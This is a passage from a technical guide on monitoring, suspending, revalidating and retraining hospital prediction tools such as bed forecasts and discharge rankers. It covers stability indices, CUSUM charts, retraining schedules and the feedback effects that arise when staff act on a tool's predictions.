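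If the laboratory feed to a bed forecast stops at noon, patients who arrive in the afternoon appear to have had no tests, and the forecast falls as if demand had dropped. The software should therefore compare the age and number of records with what is normal for that hour and weekday. If the check fails, the screen should show a fallback figure instead of the forecast. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) makes a similar case for pairing monitoring with a documented fallback.

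### The population stability index

The population stability index measures how far the distribution of an input has moved from an earlier period. Banks use it to check credit models because they may wait a year to learn which customers default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that the index lets a bank check in the meantime whether its customers still resemble those in the training data.

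The analyst divides the input into bins and adds up one term for each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, though *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper threshold at 0.2.

The table gives the index for a hypothetical emergency department where the share of patients arriving by ambulance rises from 20% to either 30% or 45%.

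| Arrival | Old share | New share | Term | New share | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 45% | 0.203 |
| Other | 80% | 70% | 0.013 | 55% | 0.094 |
| **Index** | | | **0.05** | | **0.30** |

Forecasts can remain accurate when the index is high. Suppose the department sees 200 patients a day, and the tool gives ambulance patients an average admission probability of 0.5 and everyone else 0.15. When the ambulance share rises from 20% to 45%, the forecast rises from 44 admissions to 61.5. If the share rose because a neighbouring hospital closed its emergency department, and the extra ambulance patients are as ill as the usual ones, the new forecast is right.

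But someone may instead have changed the registration screen so that "ambulance" became the default entry. The index would still be 0.30, but the patients would be the same as before and the forecast would be 17.5 beds too high. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that the index cannot distinguish a change in the population from a change in how staff record it, so someone has to find the cause.

A low index does not guarantee safety either. The rise to 30% counts as "little change", but it adds seven beds to the forecast, and all seven are wrong if a recording error caused the rise. The index would also miss the same-day treatment unit in the earlier example, because the unit changed no inputs.

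Two real laboratory changes had little effect. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health system, detected a shift in one blood test in 2023 and traced it to a new testing kit. In a simulation, the new kit had changed the predicted risk of hospitalisation by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients after 18 months. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied seven Toronto hospitals in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* and found that switching to a more sensitive troponin test at two of them caused no detectable shift.

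A prediction tool can perform worse when doctors change how often they order tests. When one Toronto hospital changed its use of two blood tests, a mortality model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. A hospital should therefore monitor how often staff order each test as well as the test results.

Small samples can produce a high index by chance. If nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the expected index is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new patients. With ten age bands and 50 patients, that is 0.18; with a week's 1,400 patients, it is 0.006. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* likewise found that detecting drift in X-rays depended heavily on sample size. The index also can't be calculated when a bin is empty in either period, so the analyst should merge rare categories first.

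### Waiting for the outcomes

How soon an analyst can check a forecast depends on what it predicts.

| Forecast | When the outcome is known |
|---|---|
| Admissions this evening | Within hours |
| Discharge within 24 or 48 hours | After one or two days |
| Nurses needed on a shift | At the end of the shift, if staff record the care patients needed |
| Missed appointment | On the day, perhaps weeks after booking |
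| Length of stay | After days or weeks |

Scoring a length-of-stay tool only on patients who have already gone home can mislead, because those patients disproportionately had short stays. Suppose that of 100 patients admitted on one day, 60 stay three days, 30 stay seven days and ten stay 30 days. The average stay for all 100 is 6.9 days. Ten days after admission, 90 patients have left, and their average stay is 4.3 days.

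A tool that predicted 4.3 days for everyone would look perfect at that point but would underestimate the group's total stay by about 260 bed-days. A tool with the correct average would appear to predict stays 2.6 days too long, and the hospital could replace it with a worse one.

To avoid this, the analyst can group patients by admission date and wait until nearly all of them have left. A faster check is whether each patient left within seven days, which is known for everyone by day eight. Survival analysis also works, because it counts a patient still in hospital on day ten as having a stay of at least ten days.

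Until outcomes are known, *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring proxies such as the distribution of predicted risks. A sudden change is a reason for the analyst to check the data, but it does not show that the predictions are wrong.

A hospital has to keep a tool's predictions until the outcomes are known. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a test of monitoring software for chest X-ray tools in which one site lost part of its results because the system kept raw data for only 30 days. A hospital with that limit would delete the predictions for its longest-staying patients before it could check them.

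The hospital should also make sure it scores the prediction that staff acted on. Epic's model for missed appointments produced 2.9 million logged predictions at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York between May and December 2025. Its AUROC was 0.646, close to the average in earlier independent studies. But the researchers scored the last prediction before each appointment, made less than 24 hours ahead. A scheduler who double-books a slot two weeks in advance relies on an earlier prediction, which is probably less accurate.

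### A control chart for bed error

A control chart plots a measure over time against limits based on its normal variation. For daily bed error, the chart has to separate a steady bias from ordinary day-to-day variation.

Suppose the silent test showed an average signed error of zero and a standard deviation of four beds. The simplest chart raises an alarm when one day's error exceeds three standard deviations, or 12 beds. It catches a sudden failure but is slow to detect a small, persistent bias.

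A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up a forecast's errors. Each day the analyst takes the number of beds by which the forecast fell short, subtracts an allowance of two beds, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 16. A second running total does the same for forecasts that are too high.

In this invented example, the forecast is about four beds too low from day 7. A minus sign means the forecast was too high.

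| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds short | 3 | −5 | 9 | −2 | 1 | −6 | 5 | 2 | 8 | −1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 13 | **17** |

The largest error came on day 3, when the forecast fell nine beds short by chance, and the total soon returned to zero. The later errors were smaller, but nearly all were in the same direction, and the total passed 16 on day 13. The 12-bed limit would not have raised an alarm.

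*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing clinical software, uses a CUSUM in this way, with the silent test as the baseline. It sets a new baseline whenever the model changes, because the old baseline describes a different tool.

### False alarms and slow detection

A tight limit catches a bias sooner but raises more false alarms. The table compares four rules for the same forecast, on the assumption that daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

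| Alarm rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a two-bed bias | Average days to detect a four-bed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day's error above 8 beds | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| One day's error above 12 beds | 370 | 155 | 44 |
| Running total above 16 | 168 | 27 | 8 |
| Running total above 20 | 465 | 38 | 10 |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 20 is the best choice for most bed forecasts. It raises fewer false alarms than the 12-bed limit and detects a four-bed bias in ten days instead of 44. The hospital should also keep the 12-bed limit, because staff should review a very large one-day error that same evening.

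When errors persist from day to day, false alarms are more common than the table shows. The analyst can apply the chart to the silent-test records to see how often it would have raised an alarm.

False alarms become more frequent as a hospital monitors more measures. If it applies the three-standard-deviation rule each day to 20 independent measures, it can expect a false alarm about every 19 days. With limits of two standard deviations, it would get at least one false alarm on about three days out of five, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms.

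It is better to set alarms on only the two or three measures that would lead someone to act, such as the age of the data and the signed bed error, and to review the rest once a month. Widening every limit would also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the detection of real errors. To bring the total for 20 measures back to about one false alarm a year, the limit for bed error would have to rise from 12 beds to about 15, and a four-bed bias would then take more than a year, on average, to detect.

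Limits also need enough baseline data. The Bern researchers used a CUSUM to track the difference in AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. It briefly reached 0.231, just above the warning threshold of 0.225, which they attributed to small numbers of patients. That is plausible, but they had estimated normal variation from only two periods, so the threshold was unreliable. Twelve weeks of daily bed-forecast errors would be enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 15%.

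### How models have shifted over several years

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues studied how models for predicting sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury performed in the years after training. They trained the models on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later years up to 2021, using data from about 370,000 hospital cases. AUROCs did not change significantly for any model at either hospital, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the specialist heart and diabetes centre.

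The number of alerts changed more. At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. For every 1,000 patients, staff would have received alerts about 53 more people, nearly all of them false alarms. The alert rate hardly changed at the heart centre. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the rise to the growing amount of data in each patient's record.

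The researchers concluded that the models remained as useful as before, because a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones showed no significant decline. However, the models might be less useful to ward staff who have to answer 45% more alerts. The study also simulated use on past records, and most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company. Still, the pattern matches the Perth bed forecasts, where the ranking deteriorated much less than the totals. The difference between the two German hospitals is a good reason for each hospital to monitor its own tools.

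A decline in one performance measure doesn't always mean that a model is failing. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died in that period fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, while overall accuracy and the AUROC were stable.

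Most of that fall happened because the outcome became less common, dropping from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The model always flags the 10% of patients with the highest risk, so even if it had kept finding the same proportion of patients who had the outcome, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 14.4%. The lower outcome rate would also explain why the drift didn't shrink when Kolla and colleagues removed the inputs that had changed most. But calibration also got worse among the highest-risk patients, so the model did have some real problems.

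If a discharge ranker always lists 30 patients, more of those names would be wrong on a holiday weekend with fewer discharges, even if it ranked patients as well as ever. An analyst should chart the number of outcomes next to the share of correct predictions before concluding that the model has got worse.

### Use, effect and differences between groups

Accuracy measures don't show whether staff use a tool. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews a warning system at two Duke hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in a year. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the system did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. For a bed forecast, a monthly review can check whether staff open it before the 4 p.m. meeting and whether it ever changes what they do. Boarding hours belong in the same review, although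 they vary too much for one bad month to be conclusive.

Amusa and colleagues found few published accounts of ongoing monitoring and even fewer that compared groups of patients. An overall average can hide a serious failure in a small group. At Mount Sinai, the model overpredicted missed appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points at most times of day. In the evening, it predicted that 31.7% of patients would be absent, but 58.5% were. Evening appointments were only 0.07% of the total, so this error would barely affect the overall figure.

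The researchers think the model failed because evening clinics offered a different mix of services, with far more women's health appointments. That may be right, but a 58.5% absence rate is so high that someone should first check whether evening staff were recording arrivals.

The monthly review should include the groups from the bias audit and the sites or clinics with unusual hours.

Some failures are temporary. During severe weather, absences at Mount Sinai rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084. A clinic manager can stop using the model's predictions to double-book until the storm has passed, and a note on the monitoring chart will keep anyone from retraining the model because of the temporary drop.

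### When to suspend a tool

When an alarm sounds, the analyst should first check the data feed, then how staff record the outcome, then any recent change in practice, and the model last. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, who together can check all four. The accountable owner, or the site manager at night, still decides whether to suspend the tool.

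Suspending a bed forecast usually does little harm. The University College London Hospitals forecast was barely more accurate than the usual average during the pandemic, so a week without it would have made little difference. Staff can therefore suspend a forecast if they reasonably suspect a fault, and investigate afterwards. Restarting it should be harder, and the owner should first ask for a written explanation of the cause and a test of the correction. The Digital Medicine Society recommends pausing a tool first, then recalibrating it, and retiring it if recalibration fails.

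A fallback works only if staff can use it at short notice, so the hospital should calculate the six-week average every day, even while the tool is working. The daily figures also give the analyst a running comparison with the tool. Kolla and colleagues recommend alerting users when a decline in performance could affect care, so the warning should appear on the screen that bed managers use as well as in the analyst's inbox.

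The limits below are starting points for a committee to adjust.

| Tool and warning sign | Who to tell | When to suspend | Manual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed forecast: data late or missing | Site manager and IT on call, at once | When the newest data are more than an hour old | Average evening admissions for that weekday over six weeks |
| Bed forecast: running total passes 20 | Head of patient flow, the same day | If the analyst can't explain and correct the bias within two working days | The same average |
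| Bed forecast: stability index above 0.25 | Technical owner and analyst, within a week | If the cause is a recording error that IT can't fix that day | The same average |
| Discharge ranker: patients listed on old or wrong data | Treating doctors and clinical owner, at once | Immediately | Ward rounds in order of the doctors' expected discharge dates |
| Missed-appointment model: one group's waits exceed the audit limit | Clinic manager and committee, the same week | Stop double booking immediately | One patient per slot, with reminders for everyone |
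| Staffing forecast: a ward starts two shifts short in a week | Director of nursing, the same day | After the second shift, for that ward | Charge nurse's estimate from current patients and their care needs |

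## Repeating the validation and retraining the model

Suspending a tool protects patients from bad forecasts but does not repair the model. The hospital first revalidates the model, then keeps, recalibrates or retrains it depending on the result. Tools that have raised no alarm also need periodic revalidation, because patients and hospital practices may have changed since the last test.

### Six years of an admission model in Perth

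Williams and colleagues measured how retraining affects a bed forecast at the general hospital in Perth. They trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, using only what staff record at triage, such as age, complaint and urgency. They then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They left one version unchanged, retrained a second every six months and retrained a third every quarter, each time adding the newest records to all the earlier ones.

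| Version | Mean AUROC | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, in the 2016–2017 training data | 0.860 | 0.035 |
| Original model, 2018–2023 | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 4.02 |
| Retrained every quarter | 0.892 | 4.48 |

These figures come from the study's results table. Its abstract has the last two bed errors the wrong way round.

The team averaged the daily differences between the summed probabilities and actual admissions over the quarter, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day, so if the original model mostly erred in one direction, its 7.42-bed error is a gap of about 3.6 percentage points between the average predicted risk and the share of patients admitted. *Perioperative risk scores* calls this comparison "calibration-in-the-large". A doctor looking at one patient would hardly notice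 that gap, but a bed manager's daily forecast would be off by about seven beds.

The training error of 0.035 is a weak baseline, and it makes the later figures look like a collapse. Fitting a model pulls its average prediction towards the average outcome in the same records, and over two years the daily overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Even a perfectly calibrated model would miss by about four beds on a typical day at this hospital. The fair comparison is between versions tested on the same later quarters. Williams and colleagues also compare their results with the 4.0 beds at University College London Hospitals, but that was an unsigned error for a single evening, so overestimates and underestimates could not cancel out.

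The half-bed gap between the two retrained versions is most likely due to randomness in the training process, so it is not a reason to retrain less often. Both versions had trained on the same records before the first and third quarters of each year, and only the quarterly version had newer records in the second and fourth. The gap differed by 0.12 beds between the two kinds of quarter, which is well within chance. The quarterly version must therefore have been 0.4 to 0.5 beds worse even when the training records were the same. A hospital that sees a half-bed improvement after retraining may likewise be seeing only the effect of this randomness.

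Williams and colleagues point out that half-yearly retraining needs half the computing. The larger saving is probably in staff time, because someone has to test and approve every new version.

The study covers one hospital, and several of its years fell during the pandemic. The forecasts were worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave. The study was also a simulation, so nobody acted on the forecasts, and each retrained version was ready as soon as a quarter ended.

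### All past data or a recent window

The retrained versions' bed error rose over the six years even though their AUROC improved. One likely reason is that old records increasingly outnumbered new ones. When the team retrained after the first quarter of 2022, that quarter was one of 25 in the training data.

Suppose doctors had changed their admission habits at the start of that quarter, no input reflected the change, and the model therefore forecast ten beds too many. Retraining on all 25 quarters would reduce the error by about 0.4 beds. Retraining on only the latest four quarters would reduce it by 2.5 beds, and doing so a year after the change would remove it entirely.

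A short window has its own risk, because last year's data may not predict this year well. The table illustrates this by applying one of the hospital's past yearly admission rates to each year's visits, without using any information about the patients.

| Year | Share admitted | Daily error using all earlier years | Daily error using the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 31.8% | 2.1 beds too few | 1.0 too few |
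| 2019 | 28.7% | 5.1 too many | 6.6 too many |
| 2020 | 29.7% | 1.5 too many | 2.0 too few |
| 2021 | 29.3% | 2.1 too many | 0.8 too many |
| 2022 | 28.1% | 4.2 too many | 2.5 too many |
| 2023 | 32.5% | 5.7 too few | 9.4 too few |
| **Average size** | | **3.5** | **3.7** |

Each training window performs better in three of the six years. A hospital can't know in advance which will do better, so the analyst should train one version on all the data and another on the last year or two, and test both on the latest three months.

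The crude method's average error is also no larger than the retrained models'. The comparison somewhat favors the crude method, since quarters vary more than years, and it would do worse from one day to the next. But this is another reason to include a very simple forecast in every revalidation.

Using the 2016–2017 admission rate throughout would also have given an average error of about 3.5 beds, so a change in how many patients doctors admitted can't fully explain the original model's error of 7.42. The model's inputs had changed too. By the population stability index, the recorded complaints had shifted a great deal in all but one quarter, and so had the time since a patient's last emergency visit in most quarters after 2020. Williams and colleagues interpret the second shift as a sign that patients were coming back more often. But they entered three years for anyone without an earlier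 visit on record, so part of the shift may come from the hospital's records getting longer. If so, the number of visits in the past 12 months would be a more stable input.

### A fixed schedule or a trigger

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and remember. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes a model for comparing hospitals' death rates that the US veterans' health system recalibrates every year. The main weakness of a fixed schedule is that the date may fall just after an unusual period, such as a bad flu season, and the new version is then fitted to data from that period.

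Penn Medicine in Philadelphia uses a model to predict how long operations will take so that schedulers can plan operating rooms. In *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*, Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026) report an average error of 39.6 minutes for operations in the first four months of 2024, compared with 51.8 minutes for the estimate built into the health record. The hospital has since put the model into use and retrains it at regular intervals, and the researchers write that describing every small change was not feasible. The published accuracy may therefore come from a version no longer in use, so a hospital needs its own record of each version and that version's test results.

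Under trigger-based updating, the hospital updates a model only when monitoring shows a decline in performance. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, simulated this for three models that predict complications after surgery in American veterans. Software monitored each model's calibration and, when it worsened, selected the smallest correction that helped, or none. Over ten years, it recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Quarterly updating would have required about 40 updates per model.

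The trigger for updating a model has to be based on what the hospital cares about. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* gives the example of updating when the C-index, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, worsens by more than 5%. The original Perth model's AUROC never fell more than 2% below its training value in any quarter, so this trigger would not have fired even when the bed error reached 13.1. A running total of signed bed errors would be a much better trigger.

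For most bed forecasts, a sensible compromise is to review the model every six months, or sooner if a trigger is met. If the current version still passes, the hospital can keep it and avoid the risk of changing it.

### Recalibration or retraining

The simplest recalibration raises or lowers every probability until the total is right. It works on the log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that no probability goes below 0 or above 1. In the earlier example, a same-day treatment unit halved the admissions in the middle group of patients, and the forecast stayed at seven beds when the hospital needed six. Subtracting 0.355 from every patient's log-odds corrects the total:

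| Patients | Old probability | After recalibration | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| **Beds** | **7.0** | **6.0** | **6.0** |

The forecast is now right for this mix of patients, but the probabilities are too low for two groups and still too high for one. On a day with ten patients in the middle group instead of five, the recalibrated model would forecast 7.6 beds when the hospital needs seven. Retraining the model on enough records from after the unit opened would correct each group's probability separately.

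Retraining a model requires more data than a simpler update because it estimates more parameters. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) made quarterly updates over six years to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | AUROC and Brier score, newest quarter only | AUROC and Brier score, latest eight quarters |
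|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603, 0.118 | 0.603, 0.118 |
| Shift all probabilities | 1 | 0.605, 0.113 | 0.608, 0.113 |
| Shift and stretch them | 2 | 0.601, 0.113 | 0.607, 0.113 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.570, 0.118 | 0.602, 0.113 |

Refitting the model on one quarter's data gave no better probabilities than leaving it unchanged, and it worsened the ranking. With two years of data, refitting performed as well as recalibration but no better.

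Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with one-year survival results and tested it on patients from the next quarter. No transplant centre could have followed this schedule, because the results would not have arrived until a year later. Bed forecasts avoid this problem, since the hospital knows each night's admissions by the next day.

An emergency department also has far more data than an intensive care unit. The Perth hospital recorded about 19,000 visits and 5,700 admissions a quarter, which is plenty for retraining. The data for the intensive care model in Leiden included only about 16 readmissions or deaths a quarter, so for a tool like that, routine recalibration is safer than retraining.

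Refitting a model can be only slightly better than recalibrating it. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a formal test favoured refitting over recalibration in both datasets. But in one of them, recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting lowered it to 0.157. *Learning from drops* recommends matching the size of the update to the fault. If the model still ranks patients as well as before but its predicted total is wrong, the analyst can start with recalibration. A worse ranking, or an error confined to one group of patients, is a reason to retrain.

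### Testing and approving the new version

Every update produces a different tool, including a recalibration that changes a single number. The procedure is a shorter form of the original local validation:

1. Find out why performance fell. Retraining on records from a broken data feed would teach the model the fault.
2. Set aside the latest 12 weeks, and build the candidates without them. The candidates could be a recalibrated version, one retrained on all data and one retrained on a recent window.
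3. Test the old version, the candidates and the six-week average on those same 12 weeks.
4. Repeat the bias audit on the version that did best.
5. Have the committee, or someone it has authorised, approve the version against rules it set beforehand.
6. Run the new version in silent mode for two weeks beside the old one, then switch. Keep the old version running in the background for three months, so that the technical owner can restore it the same day.

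Testing both versions on the same days matters because some weeks are easier to forecast than others. If the difference between their daily absolute errors has a standard deviation of two beds, 84 shared days are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 beds. Comparing the new version's errors in spring with the old version's errors in autumn would estimate it only to within about 0.9 beds, even if the season had no effect on the errors.

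The analyst may want to retrain the winning model once more with the 12 held-out weeks included, since they are the most relevant data. This is reasonable, but nobody will have tested the retrained version, which is another reason for the two weeks in silent mode.

An update can help patients on average but be worse for some of them. Davis and colleagues followed their models across 1.7 million operations and compared Black patients with white patients and women with men. The updates responded only to overall calibration. When a gap between groups had started to change, some updates closed it and others widened it. Men had 91% of the operations, so the average mostly reflects how well an update works for men. The bias audit therefore has to compare the old and new versions group by group.

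Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give an example of preset rules. Their software tests each new version of a medical model and applies the rules in a fixed order. For a model that detects sepsis, the main rules were:

| Decision on the new version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reject | It catches less than 65% of sepsis cases |
| Clinical review | It catches less than 66%, or falls more than 1.5 percentage points below the original model's 72.3% |
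| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | The new patients' data differ moderately from the old |
| Approve | It passes all the other checks |

A separate alarm applies to the version already in use. The worst case is when this alarm goes off and the update is also rejected, because the hospital then has no version it can trust.

Because of the order of the rules, a version that caught 70.2% of cases went to clinical review, while the software approved the next version even though it caught only 69.7%. An alarm about the version in use seems to have switched off the comparison with the original model. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a failing model in use strengthens the case for deploying its replacement. But a hospital with a decent manual fallback doesn't need to hurry, and it shouldn't lower the standard for a new forecast because the old one is failing.

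Their second example is a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. The rules required each new version to do at least as well as the last approved one on a fixed set of scans. The eleventh update scored 0.707 on that set, below the approved version's 0.742, so the software rejected it. On the newest scans it scored 0.931, the best result of any version. But each version was tested on a different batch of new scans, so nobody can tell whether the approved version would have done as well on that batch. For a bed forecast, a fixed test set from 2022 is a useful check that a new version hasn't gone badly wrong, but the decision to adopt it should be based on its performance in recent weeks, because those patients are most like the ones who will arrive tomorrow.

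Afdideh and colleagues designed several of the sepsis scenarios to trigger particular decisions, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative. The study shows that software can apply such rules consistently, but the choice of limits is still the committee's. For a bed forecast, the rules could be:

| Result on the latest 12 weeks | Decision |
|---|---|
| Average signed error of more than two beds, or a fault in the data | Reject |
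| Average absolute error no better than the old version's | Keep the old version |
| Better overall, but worse for one type of ward or group of patients | The full committee decides |
| Better overall, but trained on an unusual period or with a new input | Approve for eight weeks, with weekly reviews |
| Better overall, and no worse for any group | Approve |

If the old version also has a signed error of more than two beds, it is not safe to keep, and the fallback should replace it.

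### How a tool changes its own future data

Revalidation and retraining both use the hospital's records as evidence of what would have happened without the tool, and the records become less reliable for this once staff act on its predictions. If a discharge tool ranks a patient near the top, staff arrange transport and medicines early, so the patient leaves sooner. The record then seems to confirm the ranking, and a retrained model will rank similar patients even higher.

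Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when using an accurate model to guide treatment harms patients. In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours and raises the model's AUROC.

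The same arithmetic applies to a discharge ranker. Suppose it sorts patients into two equal groups, with A ranked above B. Without a discharge coordinator, 50% of group A and 40% of group B leave within 48 hours. A coordinator would raise either group's rate by ten percentage points. After launch, only group A has a coordinator.

| Before the tool | Left within 48 hours, before | Left within 48 hours, after | AUROC | Effect |
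|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had a coordinator | A 50%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% | 0.55 to 0.60 | Group A gains |
| Everybody had a coordinator | A 60%, B 50% | A 60%, B 40% | 0.55 to 0.60 | Group B loses |

The two hospitals have identical records after launch and the same rise in AUROC, so an analyst can tell the benefit from the harm only by knowing what staff did before. The formal proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simple case, with two kinds of patient and a past policy that treated everyone alike. Real wards are more complicated. They recommend this reasoning only for judging a tool that a hospital has already adopted without a proper trial.

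They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff use it to choose treatments, it has not changed any outcomes, and so was no use for that purpose. This result doesn't carry over to bed forecasts. A forecast of seven admissions is useful if seven patients arrive and seven beds are ready, and it isn't meant to change how many patients are admitted. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, compare such predictions to weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. A discharge ranker is more like a published forecast of the oil price, which can move the price as buyers react.

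Feedback can also make a good tool look bad. Suppose a clinic calls every patient whose predicted chance of missing an appointment is above 30%, and the calls reduce one group's chance from 40% to 20%. A model retrained on those records predicts 20% for that group, so the clinic stops calling them and their absences return to 40%.

### What retraining did in a simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this problem with data from 130,000 patients in two health systems. Their first model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. To represent staff saving some of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged, the researchers changed those patients' records from death to survival, then retrained the model on the altered records.

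At the lowest setting, staff saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients. After one retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms per 1,000 survivors rose from 560 to 730. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining.

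The headline figures probably overstate the damage from successful treatment alone, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died of neglect. If 50 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 45 of them, saving 5% of those changes about two records from death to survival. The model also rates 418 of the 950 survivors as low-risk, and 1% neglect changes about four of their records from survival to death. These extra deaths are hard for the next model to predict, so it has to flag many more survivors to catch 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect, which is plausible, but the headline figures include the effect of neglect.

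One tool can also distort the data used to build another. In a second simulation, staff used a model that predicted kidney injury, and researchers later trained a model to predict deaths from the same records. Preventing 5% of the correctly predicted kidney injuries lowered the later model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.58. Something similar could happen if a hospital's discharge ranker shortens some patients' stays and a new length-of-stay model is trained on those patients' records.

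### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies depend on knowing which predictions staff acted on. The override log records some of this, but it also needs to record when staff followed the tool and what help the patient got. Vaid and colleagues warn that without this information, a team may have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction when it retrains the model.

| Remedy | Cost or weakness |
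|---|---|
| Add an input that shows which patients staff helped because of the tool | In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, models relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients |
| Leave those patients out of the training data, or give them less weight | Less data, especially on the outcome of interest, and the remaining patients may not be typical |
| Choose wards at random to use the tool, and compare outcomes | Expensive and slow; the model may be out of date by the end |
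| Build a model that predicts the outcome with and without help | Needs data from a trial, or records of everything that influenced who got help |

Vaid and colleagues simulated only adding the input and removing patients from the data, and neither fully restored the models' performance. Balcarcel and colleagues regard a model that predicts outcomes with and without help as a fundamental improvement, but few hospitals have the data to build one. They say the least desirable choice is to ignore the problem and hope that the effects stay small. That choice may still be acceptable for a reminder-call model, because a clinic can keep a record of its calls and check whether absences go up when the calls stop.

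A discharge ranker needs more care. Having it predict medical readiness instead of discharge removes much of the feedback, because arranging transport early doesn't make patients recover faster. Doctors still have to record readiness before they look at the ranking.

The hospital can also assign a little of the help at random. If staff can help ten patients a day, they could take nine from the ranking and draw the tenth at random from the other patients who are well enough to be considered. After six months, about 180 patients would have been helped through the random draw. That is enough to estimate the share of them who left within 48 hours to within about seven percentage points. Comparing them with similar patients who weren't drawn also gives a rough idea of what the help achieves. The drawback is that each day one patient whom the tool would have chosen has to wait for the usual arrangements.
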